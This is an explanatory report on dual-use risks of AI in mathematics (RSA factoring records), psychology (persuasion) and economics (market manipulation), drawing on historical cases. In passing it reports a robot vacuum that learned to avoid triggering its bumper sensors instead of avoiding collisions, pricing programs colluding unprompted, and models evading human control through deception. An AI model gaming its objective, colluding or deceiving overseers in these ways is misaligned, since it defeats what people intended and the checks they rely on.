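# Dual-use risks of AI in mathematics, psychology and economics

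## What dual use means, and the basic ideas from the three fields

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The same chemistry yields pesticides and nerve agents, and the same software can find a security hole for an engineer who wants to fix it or a thief who wants to exploit it. Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do is dual-use, including answering questions, writing programs and carrying out research. Developers have mostly tested their models for dual-use risks in two areas, hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other kinds of expertise can also do damage. Mathematics protects bank transfers and private messages, so a mathematical discovery can expose them. Psychology explains why people change their minds, which is useful to both therapists and swindlers. Economics explains how markets and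 trading nations fail, and someone could use that knowledge to make them fail.

### How the term reached AI

In arms control, "dual use" meant civilian technology that armies could also use. Export law keeps a version of this meaning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), part of the US export regulations, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the ten categories of the US control list, which range from nuclear goods to propulsion systems and include one for telecommunications and information security. The list therefore already covers applied mathematics in the form of encryption products, but it does not cover psychology or economics.

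Export control works best on goods that have to be shipped, and the case of biology shows that it fits knowledge badly. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired its committee, described the dilemma that the techniques that reveal how life works and lead to vaccines can also produce new biological weapons. The committee rejected the way nuclear material is guarded as a model, because the equipment, skills and information used in biology had already spread around the world, and nobody could draw the line between legitimate and forbidden research in advance or check it from a distance.

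The committee instead proposed reviewing particular experiments before anyone ran them. Its executive summary, on the National Academies' site, lists seven classes of "experiments of concern". They include making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen resistant to drugs, and helping it spread, infect new hosts or escape detection. Local biosafety committees would review proposed experiments first and pass hard cases to a national body, while journals would regulate publication themselves. The committee held that biologists have a duty to avoid contributing to biological weapons, but that they can't be required to guarantee that their findings will never help someone make one.

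US policy then tried to define which research warranted concern. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), records the definition in the 2012 federal policy. "Dual use research of concern" meant life-sciences research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat. Most of biology could conceivably be misused, so the words "reasonably" and "directly" do most to narrow the definition.

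The term "dual use" no longer appears in the title of the main US policy. According to ASPR, the government replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research in July 2026 with a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven prohibited outcomes, most of which resemble the Fink committee's classes. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign "entity of concern". The White House science office will convene a group to monitor this overlap between AI and biology.

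AI researchers had taken up the term by 2018. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged other AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, and gave an economic reason. Many attacks are rare because they need skilled labour. If AI supplies that labour cheaply, more people can attack, more often, and against more targets. They listed automated persuasion and deception among the threats, and asked for more specialists from fields other than AI to join the discussion.

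The term entered US AI policy in October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that

- developers train on broad data, generally without human labelling of each example;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- applies across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or could with easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

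A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. The order's examples of risky tasks were helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. The order also mentioned economic security, but gave no example to show developers what to test for.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported to Congress, but the phrase is still used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies "dual-use" to all general-purpose AI and again takes its examples from biology and hacking. A new order of June 2026 uses hacking ability alone to identify "covered frontier models", an approach that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares to controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors.

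### Uplift, and why testing settled on weapons and hacking

A model that explains how to grow a virus adds nothing for a user who would have found the same explanation in a library. Evaluators therefore try to measure *uplift*, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something compared with the tools they already had. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance with those tools alone, uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, or sometimes the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Evaluators cannot estimate *p*₀ from an alarming chatbot answer alone.

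*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows why the baseline matters. The researchers asked people with little or no relevant training to write attack plans. One group had only internet search, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the model-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

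*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Of the 77 who could use leading language models, 4 finished the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but with only nine successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with a range that includes no effect. The models date from mid-2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the trial's method is now much more useful than its estimates.

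A badly chosen task can hide uplift altogether. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without any AI mostly completed the protocol, which left a model little room to help. The researchers called uplift "not well defined" and argued that specifying the attacker's identity, goals and resources makes it clearer.

This advice matters even more outside biology. A novice is a sensible test subject for weapons because the fear is that many more people could make them. With a cipher, the worry may be what a model does for a professional or does alone, because once someone finds an attack, others can run it. The natural baseline for persuasion is the message a competent human would have written, and for trading it is the software the firm already runs.

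*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three dangers on which developers agree: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds harmful manipulation. Neither list includes economic harm or treats mathematical code-breaking as a separate risk.

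Part of the explanation is probably that weapons are easier to test for. Chin classes CBRN risk as deliberate misuse with a direct path from a capable model to mass injury. An evaluator can split that path into steps and ask specialists to score each one, as Gupta and colleagues did with scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Governments also had treaties and trained specialists in these areas long before people worried about chatbots. Economic harm usually depends on how thousands of other people react, and a manipulative message may do little to any one reader and matter only when millions receive it. These differences have no bearing on how large the harm could be.

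### Public-key encryption and work factors

Older ciphers use one secret key for both locking and unlocking, so the two parties have to share it beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each person has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, makes such a pair from two prime numbers. A toy key shows every step:

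1. Choose two primes, *p* = 61 and *q* = 53, and multiply them: *n* = 3233.
2. Compute (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. Choose a number that shares no factor with 3120, here *e* = 17. The public key is the pair *n* and *e*.
4. Find the number *d* for which *e* × *d* leaves remainder 1 on division by 3120. Here *d* = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. This is the private key.

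To encrypt the message 65, the sender raises it to the power *e* and keeps only the remainder on division by *n*, which mathematicians write as "mod *n*":

65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790

Nobody has to write out the huge power. Squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder each time gives 992 for 65², 1232 for 65⁴, 1547 for 65⁸ and 789 for 65¹⁶. One more multiplication by 65 gives 2790. The recipient reverses the operation with the private key:

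2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 65

This works because of a theorem about remainders. If a whole number smaller than 3233 is raised to a power that is one more than a multiple of 3120, dividing the result by 3233 leaves the original number as the remainder.

An eavesdropper sees 3233, 17 and 2790, but also needs 3120, and computing that requires *p* and *q*. Because 3233 is so small, the eavesdropper can find them by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the sixteenth prime, 53, divides it exactly and leaves 61. Anyone who factors *n* can compute 3120, then get the private key *d* by the same quick calculation that the owner used, and then decrypt the message.

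Real RSA keys commonly use an *n* of 2048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Trial division would take far too long on a number that size, so the key's safety depends on how large a number better methods can factor. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. People trust RSA because able people have spent decades looking for a fast enough method and have published none. Much of the world's security depends on that record, which is one reason it matters how good AI becomes at mathematics.

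Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack by its *work factor*, the number of operations it needs, written as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need roughly one second for 2⁶⁰ operations, two weeks for 2⁸⁰ and ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸. Saying that an attack has become a thousand times faster therefore means little without the starting point. An improvement from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹¹⁸ would still leave that machine with ten billion years of work, while an improvement from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁷⁰ would cut two weeks to about twenty minutes.

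### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. A doctor who shows a smoker the figures on lung cancer is persuading but not manipulating. A caller who pretends to be a grandchild in trouble and asks for money is doing both. A company that hides the button for cancelling a subscription on its website is manipulating without persuading, because it influences customers without telling them anything.

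A message can be accurate and still be manipulative. A casino that sends a recovering gambler an accurate offer late at night is exploiting a weakness. To do this deliberately, the casino has to know something about the gambler, and Brundage and colleagues expected new attacks to use an improved ability to analyse people's behaviour, moods and beliefs from available data. A study that records how far opinions moved has measured persuasion, but researchers also have to look at how the message moved them to find manipulation.

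### Market manipulation, collusion and economic warfare

*Market manipulation* means deliberately creating a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. Suppose a trader who owns a company's shares places very large orders to buy more, without intending to complete them. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up. The first trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the orders.

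*Collusion* is cooperation between competitors to keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Two petrol stations at a crossroads buy petrol at 1.50 a litre and sell it at 1.60 while they compete. The owners then agree to charge 1.80. In *algorithmic collusion*, pricing programs reach a similar result without an agreement between their owners. Each station's program learns that the other matches any price cut within minutes, so cutting prices gains nothing, and both prices drift up towards 1.80.

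*Economic warfare* is deliberate damage to another state's economy through trade, finance, currency or supply. A country that mines nearly all of some metal might stop selling it to a rival whose car factories cannot run without it. The analysis behind such a move is dual-use because the rival can use it to decide which metals to stockpile, and the mining country can use it to decide which ones to withhold.

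In all these cases, a harmless act can look the same from outside as a harmful one. Honest traders cancel orders every day, neighbouring shops match each other's prices, and governments restrict exports to protect their own industries. The difference is usually intent or an agreement, neither of which can be seen in a price.

### What counts as evidence in each field

Mathematics produces proofs and computations. Anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3233, whether a person or an AI found the factors, and proof-checking software can similarly check a long argument. Disputes tend to be about the resources needed to use a result against a real system.

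Psychologists rely on randomised experiments. They randomly assign people to talk to an AI model or read a comparison message, so if the groups' averages differ by more than chance would produce, the model caused the difference. The finding is established only for the people, topics and weeks that the experiment covered, and ethics rules stop researchers from trying the most harmful versions.

Economists work with simulations and market records. They can run a simulated market a thousand times and change one rule at a time, but the results may not hold under different rules. Market records cover trades made with real money, but they don't show how the same market would have behaved without the suspect program, and they seldom show why a trader acted.

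## Arguments about how expert knowledge becomes harm, and three past cases

Much of the concern about mathematics, psychology and economics rests on an argument about costs, which runs as follows.

1. Harm has needed expertise, and expertise has been scarce. Breaking a cipher, running a convincing fraud or rigging a market takes skills that people spend years learning, and most of those who have them can earn a good living honestly.
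2. AI models make expertise cheap, so, as Brundage and colleagues warned, more people can attack.
3. An attacker in these fields needs no pathogen and no fissile material, so no supplier can refuse the order.
4. Repair is slow. If someone breaks a widely used cipher, every bank, browser and phone that relies on it has to change to another.

The third step marks the clearest difference from weapons, because a cryptanalyst may need only a computer and a swindler may need only a phone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master hands-on skills. Governments can intervene at each of these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology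 products. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is why controls on them have been at least partly enforceable.

Even so, the step is too strong as stated. Some attacks on ciphers need enormous computing power, mass persuasion needs an audience and often personal data, and a government can't withhold a metal from a rival unless it controls the supply. The company that runs a model is also a supplier and can refuse a user. Refusal only works until a comparable model is available elsewhere, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

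The fourth step is strongest for mathematics. A software company can correct one program and send out an update, but a cipher works only if both ends of a connection use it. A replacement therefore has to reach every machine that uses the old cipher, including those that nobody maintains. Changing the cipher also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### Schneier's argument about loopholes

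The security writer Bruce Schneier extends this reasoning from software to rules of every kind. A tax code is a set of procedures that turn facts about a taxpayer into a bill. Its loopholes correspond to vulnerabilities, avoidance schemes to exploits, and lawyers and accountants to hackers.

Schneier has become more confident over time that AI will find exploitable flaws in social systems. In *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020), he argued that people could hack financial regulation, the market economy, democracy and human thinking as well as the tax code, but called the use of AI to find new hacks "still science fiction, but it's not stupid science fiction". In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he predicted that AI would eventually exploit such systems at unprecedented speed, scale and scope. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026), he expected models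 to be as effective at finding tax loopholes as at finding software vulnerabilities, and was confident that the major investment banks were already secretly looking for such loopholes.

Schneier's evidence for this is an analogy with Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. He gives no example of a bank's results. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) found leading models "generally mediocre" but occasionally brilliant, though those models are now more than a year old.

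The analogy is weakest on checking whether an attack works. An AI agent that suspects a hole in a browser can run the attack and see, while a tax scheme may not be properly tested until an inspector or a judge examines it years later. Schneier answers that lawyers and accountants will weed out the schemes that fail, but the client still has to pay them, so the cost falls by less than it does in software. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this is right, mathematics is probably the most exposed of the three fields, because a computer can check a factor or a proof.

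Schneier's argument about repair is stronger. Software vendors can patch a flaw in days, while countries generally take years to amend a tax code. People who profit from a tax loophole can also lobby to keep it open, which criminals who exploit a browser flaw cannot do. Several US administrations have tried to close the carried-interest loophole, which people have exploited for decades, and lobbyists have stopped them each time.

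Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that Schneier worries more about an AI that exploits a system without anyone asking it to. For example, a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid objects trained it not to set off its bumper sensors, and it learned to hit things without triggering them. Pricing programs that collude without being told to would be an economic example of the same problem.

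### A simple model of expected harm

For deliberate misuse, a simple formula helps to show which step of the argument does the work:

expected harm = capable actors × chance each one tries × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people are able to commit some fraud and that each has a 1% chance of trying it in a given year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million a week for the 50 weeks it takes to fix the weakness. The expected result is ten attempts a year, one success and $50 million of harm.

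AI might change three of the factors. Each row of the table adds one change. The chance of trying stays at 1% throughout, on the assumption that a model doesn't give anyone a motive.

| Change, added to those above | Capable actors | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Ten times as many people become capable | 10,000 | 10% | $50 million | $500 million |
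| Attempts succeed twice as often | 10,000 | 20% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Defenders use the same models and stop 98% of attempts | 10,000 | 2% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Defenders close the weakness in 5 weeks instead of 50 | 10,000 | 2% | $5 million | $10 million |

Expected harm ends up lower than it began, even though ten times as many people can attack. The formula is therefore consistent with both sides' positions. Most of the disagreement is about how large the changes in the last two rows will be, and how long after the changes in the first two they will happen. Uplift tests can't settle this because they don't measure how many people would try.

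The formula also makes assumptions that fit these fields poorly. It treats attempts as independent, but if one mathematician published a fast way to factor large numbers, everyone else's chance of success would jump. It assigns the same damage to every success, but ten propaganda campaigns aimed at the same voters compete for their attention. Its result is an average, which hides rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $50 million, though few governments would treat the two alike.

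### Objections from adoption, gullibility and defence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions limit AI's effects on the world more than the abilities of models do. They separate AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds, and expect transformative effects to take decades because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI will not be slow to spread.

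Kapoor and Narayanan argue that slow adoption of AI doesn't mean misuse will be slow too, because an attacker doesn't have to go through organisational adoption to cause harm. Their case on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Slow institutions may make misuse worse. Kapoor and colleagues hold that the pace of AI's effects depends on how fast people and organisations change. If so, replacing a cipher or amending a tax code will be slow too, while a small group of attackers has little to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to conceding this when they blame the US government's weak record on resilience on its accumulated veto points. They still prefer resilience to restricting models, because restrictions would gain only a few months.

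One objection that applies to psychology is the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's argument that people are harder to fool than most of us suppose. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) discusses his idea of "open vigilance", which is that people are open to sound arguments and trustworthy sources but also check whether a claim is plausible and its source credible. They change their minds much more readily about trivial things than about deeply held beliefs.

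Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this kind of evidence to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) and concluded that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their reasons, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, were that targeted messages have little effect on most recipients, who don't pay attention to them, and that better AI does little to improve the systems that deliver them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay looked back at the 2024 elections and found that the predicted outsized effects did not happen.

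Voters are hard to persuade, though, because they often have firm views and hear from many other people. A swindler needs to convince only one person, usually about something the victim has no opinion on yet. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* describes how Mercier lost 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor in need of a taxi. The point about inattention also fits advertisements better than chatbots, since someone who has opened a conversation is already paying attention. Experiments are needed to find out whether a psychological profile makes a model more persuasive in such a conversation.

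One objection is that defenders can use the same models as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan cite earlier tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the internet's early years, when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, were painless.

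Schneier also expects AI to favour defenders of software in the long run, after a more dangerous period in which many systems go unpatched. It is much less clear that defenders will have the same advantage in the other fields. Cryptographers can use AI to attack a new cipher before anyone relies on it, but if they find a fundamental flaw in one already in use, they can only replace it. A tax authority can search the tax code for loopholes, but has to ask the legislature to close them. Listeners have to protect themselves from persuasion, and few will use a second model to check the first one's output.

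### What a past case can show

Past cases can help test these arguments by showing that a kind of harm is possible or by revealing an obstacle that an argument left out. They can't show how likely the harm is, because the known cases are those that became scandals or came out of archives, and successful attacks that stayed secret are missing. Nobody can rerun events without the expertise in question to see what would have happened. GCHQ's secret cryptography, Cambridge Analytica and Operation Bernhard all predate today's AI models, so they are better evidence about how knowledge becomes harm than about what AI adds.

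### GCHQ's secret cryptography and the 1990s export controls

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption before the academics who became famous for it. A cryptography text on O'Reilly's site dates James Ellis's internal report to 1970, Clifford Cocks's variant of RSA to 1973 and Malcolm Williamson's reports to 1974 and 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the general idea in 1976, and RSA followed a year later. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. That month it began putting the old papers on the internet, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

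Secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of about six years on the idea of public key encryption and four on RSA, but it made little use of either. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, explains that GCHQ didn't see the invention as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and that digital signatures didn't occur to its researchers. Armies felt less need for these than businesses, which had to deal with strangers. Ellis told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did," according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

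Once governments could no longer keep encryption secret, they tried to control it. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors so that it could always read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with RSA source code. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that Britain's GCHQ pressed for a ban on public-key encryption unless the government held everyone's private keys. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the US restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

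Kapoor and Narayanan treat this case as a warning against restricting dual-use technology by reflex. The knowledge was very hard to contain and its benefits turned out to be huge, which supports their view. But encryption mainly protects people. A fast method of breaking RSA would have far fewer legitimate uses, so people would lose much less if it were kept secret while they switched to another cipher.

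The independent rediscovery is more relevant to code-breaking. Outsiders caught up with GCHQ within a few years and without AI, so someone who finds a secret attack today should not count on being the only one who knows about it for long. This evidence also comes from a secret that was eventually revealed. When GCHQ announced its work, Schneier noted that outsiders still didn't know whether the US National Security Agency had invented public-key cryptography before hearing of the British work.

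### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main trading name of the SCL group, a British business that sold data-driven campaigning to politicians. It became notorious for using Facebook data to predict the personalities of American voters, in four steps:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected their "likes".
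2. The app took data on its users' Facebook friends as well. Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people, or 290 for each user.
3. Kogan used the quiz scores and likes to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.
4. SCL matched data on about 30 million US voters to its own files by name, birth date and location. It then predicted their politics and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertisements.

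The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tried to reconstruct this work from seized computers and 700 terabytes of data. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that SCL had mostly used well-known algorithms from free software libraries. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy on anyone new was "likely much lower". SCL's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about its leaders' public claims.

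The ICO also found that the company had played no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership beyond some initial enquiries. Kogan had given it data on US voters, which would have been no use in the referendum. The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 US presidential campaign, but could not determine which data went into which campaign.

Byline Times (2020) objected that commentators had misreported the ICO's letter as clearing everyone involved, when its scope was limited. The ICO enforces data law and did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. Its findings are therefore good evidence that Cambridge Analytica oversold its methods, but weak evidence about whether better profiling would work.

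The case fits the argument for concern poorly in two ways. Technical expertise was not especially scarce, since the company could download most of what it used. Facebook, which supplied the data, could also have stopped the project. It announced limits on apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request for extended access that May, but it let the app keep running through a grace period. Kogan's company signed its contract with SCL in June. People lost privacy whether or not the advertisements worked, and Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty.

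### Operation Bernhard

In early 1940 a German intelligence officer, Alfred Naujocks, received orders to set up a factory for forging British banknotes. According to The National Archives' *Bombing bank notes*, Hitler wanted aircraft to scatter the forgeries over Britain. Civilians would pick them up and spend them, nobody would know which notes were real, and the chaos would cover an invasion. The economic idea was simple, because paper money keeps its value only while people trust it, but making the notes was hard. From the end of 1942 prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, some of them convicted forgers, did the work as slave labour.

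Instead of dropping the notes, Germany used them to pay for imports from neutral countries and to fund its spies. British investigators later counted 8,965,085 forgeries with a face value of £134.6 million, of which about £10.4 million (7.7%) had gone into circulation, mostly in Spain and Portugal. Tiley writes in *The Third Reich's Bank of England* that up to a third of all British notes in existence by 1945 were counterfeit, a figure that presumably includes those that never circulated.

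That small share still did damage. MI5, the British security service, reported in 1945 that the forgers had destroyed confidence in the notes abroad, and that people in neutral Europe would take them only at a very large discount. In terms of the expected-harm formula, the damage depended on how many people had heard about the forgeries as well as how many notes the forgers passed.

The Bank of England detected the forgeries through their serial numbers. According to the Bank's *Operation Bernhard*, the forgers could not work out the numbering system and had to reuse genuine numbers, although other histories say they did work it out. A clerk checking a note against the Bank's ledgers saw that the Bank had already paid out on that number. The Bank dates this first detection to 1943, while Tiley writes that the Bank received forged £10 notes in September 1942.

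How much the forgeries disrupted Britain's currency depends on why the larger notes were withdrawn, which is disputed. The Bank says that it responded to the forgeries by withdrawing every note above £5, and the £10 note did not return until 1964. Ministers gave other reasons at the time. Hansard (1943) records that in March 1943 the Chancellor told Parliament that the Bank had impounded one forgery for every five million notes paid in the previous year, and called the number in circulation "insignificant". A month later, also in Hansard, the Chancellor announced the end of notes of £10 and upwards. The stated aims were to simplify the note issue and to hinder people who wanted to evade exchange control, the wartime limits on moving money abroad.

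A government at war had reason to keep quiet about forgeries, so these statements don't prove much. But the author's reply to a reader of the National Archives article, which cites Treasury files, also gives exchange control more weight than forgery. The Bank of England's own wartime history complicates the question further by calling evasion and the black market "a secondary consideration". The clearest response to the forgeries was a £5 note with a metallic strip, which the Bank rushed out after the extent of the forgeries became apparent in late 1945.

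Operation Bernhard is mixed evidence for the argument about easily available expertise. Germany had a state's resources and forced skilled people to work for it, yet it put less than a tenth of the forgeries into use. Advice from an AI model would not have supplied the paper or the people to pass the notes. But the only remedy MI5 could suggest was to withdraw the old notes and issue new ones, much as a broken cipher would force all its users to switch to another.

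## Factoring records and the safety of RSA

An attacker can defeat RSA in three ways. The first, a faster factoring algorithm, would do the most damage because it would weaken every key at once. The second is to run the known algorithm on more computers or use the same computers more efficiently, which so far endangers only short keys. The third is to exploit a mistake in how a product generates or uses its keys. Careful programming can prevent such mistakes, but *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that it does not protect against factoring.

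In 2026, AI systems helped people use computers better and attack some of the ways products use RSA, but nobody published a fundamentally faster way to factor numbers on ordinary computers.

### How the number field sieve works

The fastest published method for numbers as long as real RSA keys is the general number field sieve, which relies on the school algebra identity *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). If *a*² and *b*² leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, then *n* divides (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). With luck, one of *n*'s two primes divides *a* + *b* and the other divides *a* − *b*. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers then extracts a prime quickly, however long the numbers are. The lecture-style notes *quadratic sieve*, which cover an older method with the same basic structure, put the chance of success at 50% for each such pair.

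Guessing a suitable pair is hopeless for large *n*, so the software assembles one from smaller pieces. Here is the idea for *n* = 1649:

1. 41² = 1681, which is 1649 + 32, and 32 = 2⁵.
2. 43² = 1849, which is 1649 + 200, and 200 = 2³ × 5².
3. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80², because each prime now occurs an even number of times.
4. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder on division by 1649. Since 41 × 43 = 1763 leaves remainder 114, 114 can stand in for it.
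5. The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

The number field sieve does this on an enormous scale, in four stages. In polynomial selection, the software chooses formulas that generate the numbers to test, and a good choice keeps those numbers small. Sieving searches for numbers that break up entirely into small primes, as 32 and 200 did. Each successful result is called a "relation" and, in the number field sieve, involves two such numbers, one of them from an extended number system called a number field. Linear algebra then picks out a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times. The square-root stage computes *a* and *b* from that set and takes the greatest common divisor.

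The number of operations grows roughly as

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3) )

where ln is the natural logarithm, so ln *n* is proportional to the number of digits in *n*. The power of one-third on ln *n* matters most. It makes the sieve far quicker than trial division, but the work still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. Going from a 1,024-bit key to a 2,048-bit key multiplies it by about a billion.

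This formula is heuristic because it assumes that the numbers in the sieving stage break into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size. On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof by Cogentic, its system of AI agents, that an algorithm can factor any whole number in a running time with the same one-third power, without unproven assumptions. The best proven result until then dated from 1992 and had a power of one-half (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency security firm Ledger, pointed out that the work offers no faster attack and does not change the basis for recommended key lengths (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*). The proof sets an upper limit on how long factoring takes, but it doesn't show that factoring must be slow, which remains unproven.

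### The records of September 2026

In 1991 the company that RSA's inventors had founded published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. Some of the names give the number's length in decimal digits, and others give it in binary digits, or bits. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits (862 bits), while RSA-896 has 896 bits (270 decimal digits). RSA-896 once carried a $75,000 prize (MathWorld, 2003), but the contest ended long before anyone factored it.

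The record before September 2026 was RSA-250, an 829-bit number. A team factored it in February 2020 using about 2,700 core-years of computation, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the team used tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divides RSA-260. Anyone could confirm this with one division, but the method was unclear at first. Lu joked about using pencil and paper, and *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) reported the next day that Lu had apparently not used AI. Lu corrected this in a technical account on 9 September, explaining that the factorisation used the number field sieve and that Cognition's Devin coding agents had helped to write and optimise the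 code, tune its parameters and organise the computation. The factors alone don't show how they were found, so somebody with a secret algorithm could publish the same digits and credit the number field sieve.

Much of the gain came from moving the work to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models. kjfriedo summarises Lu's figures in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Polynomial selection took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the linear algebra used a table with 656 million rows. Lu put the total at about 13.5 GPU-years, worth some $414,000 at market prices, and estimated that the new code had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work.

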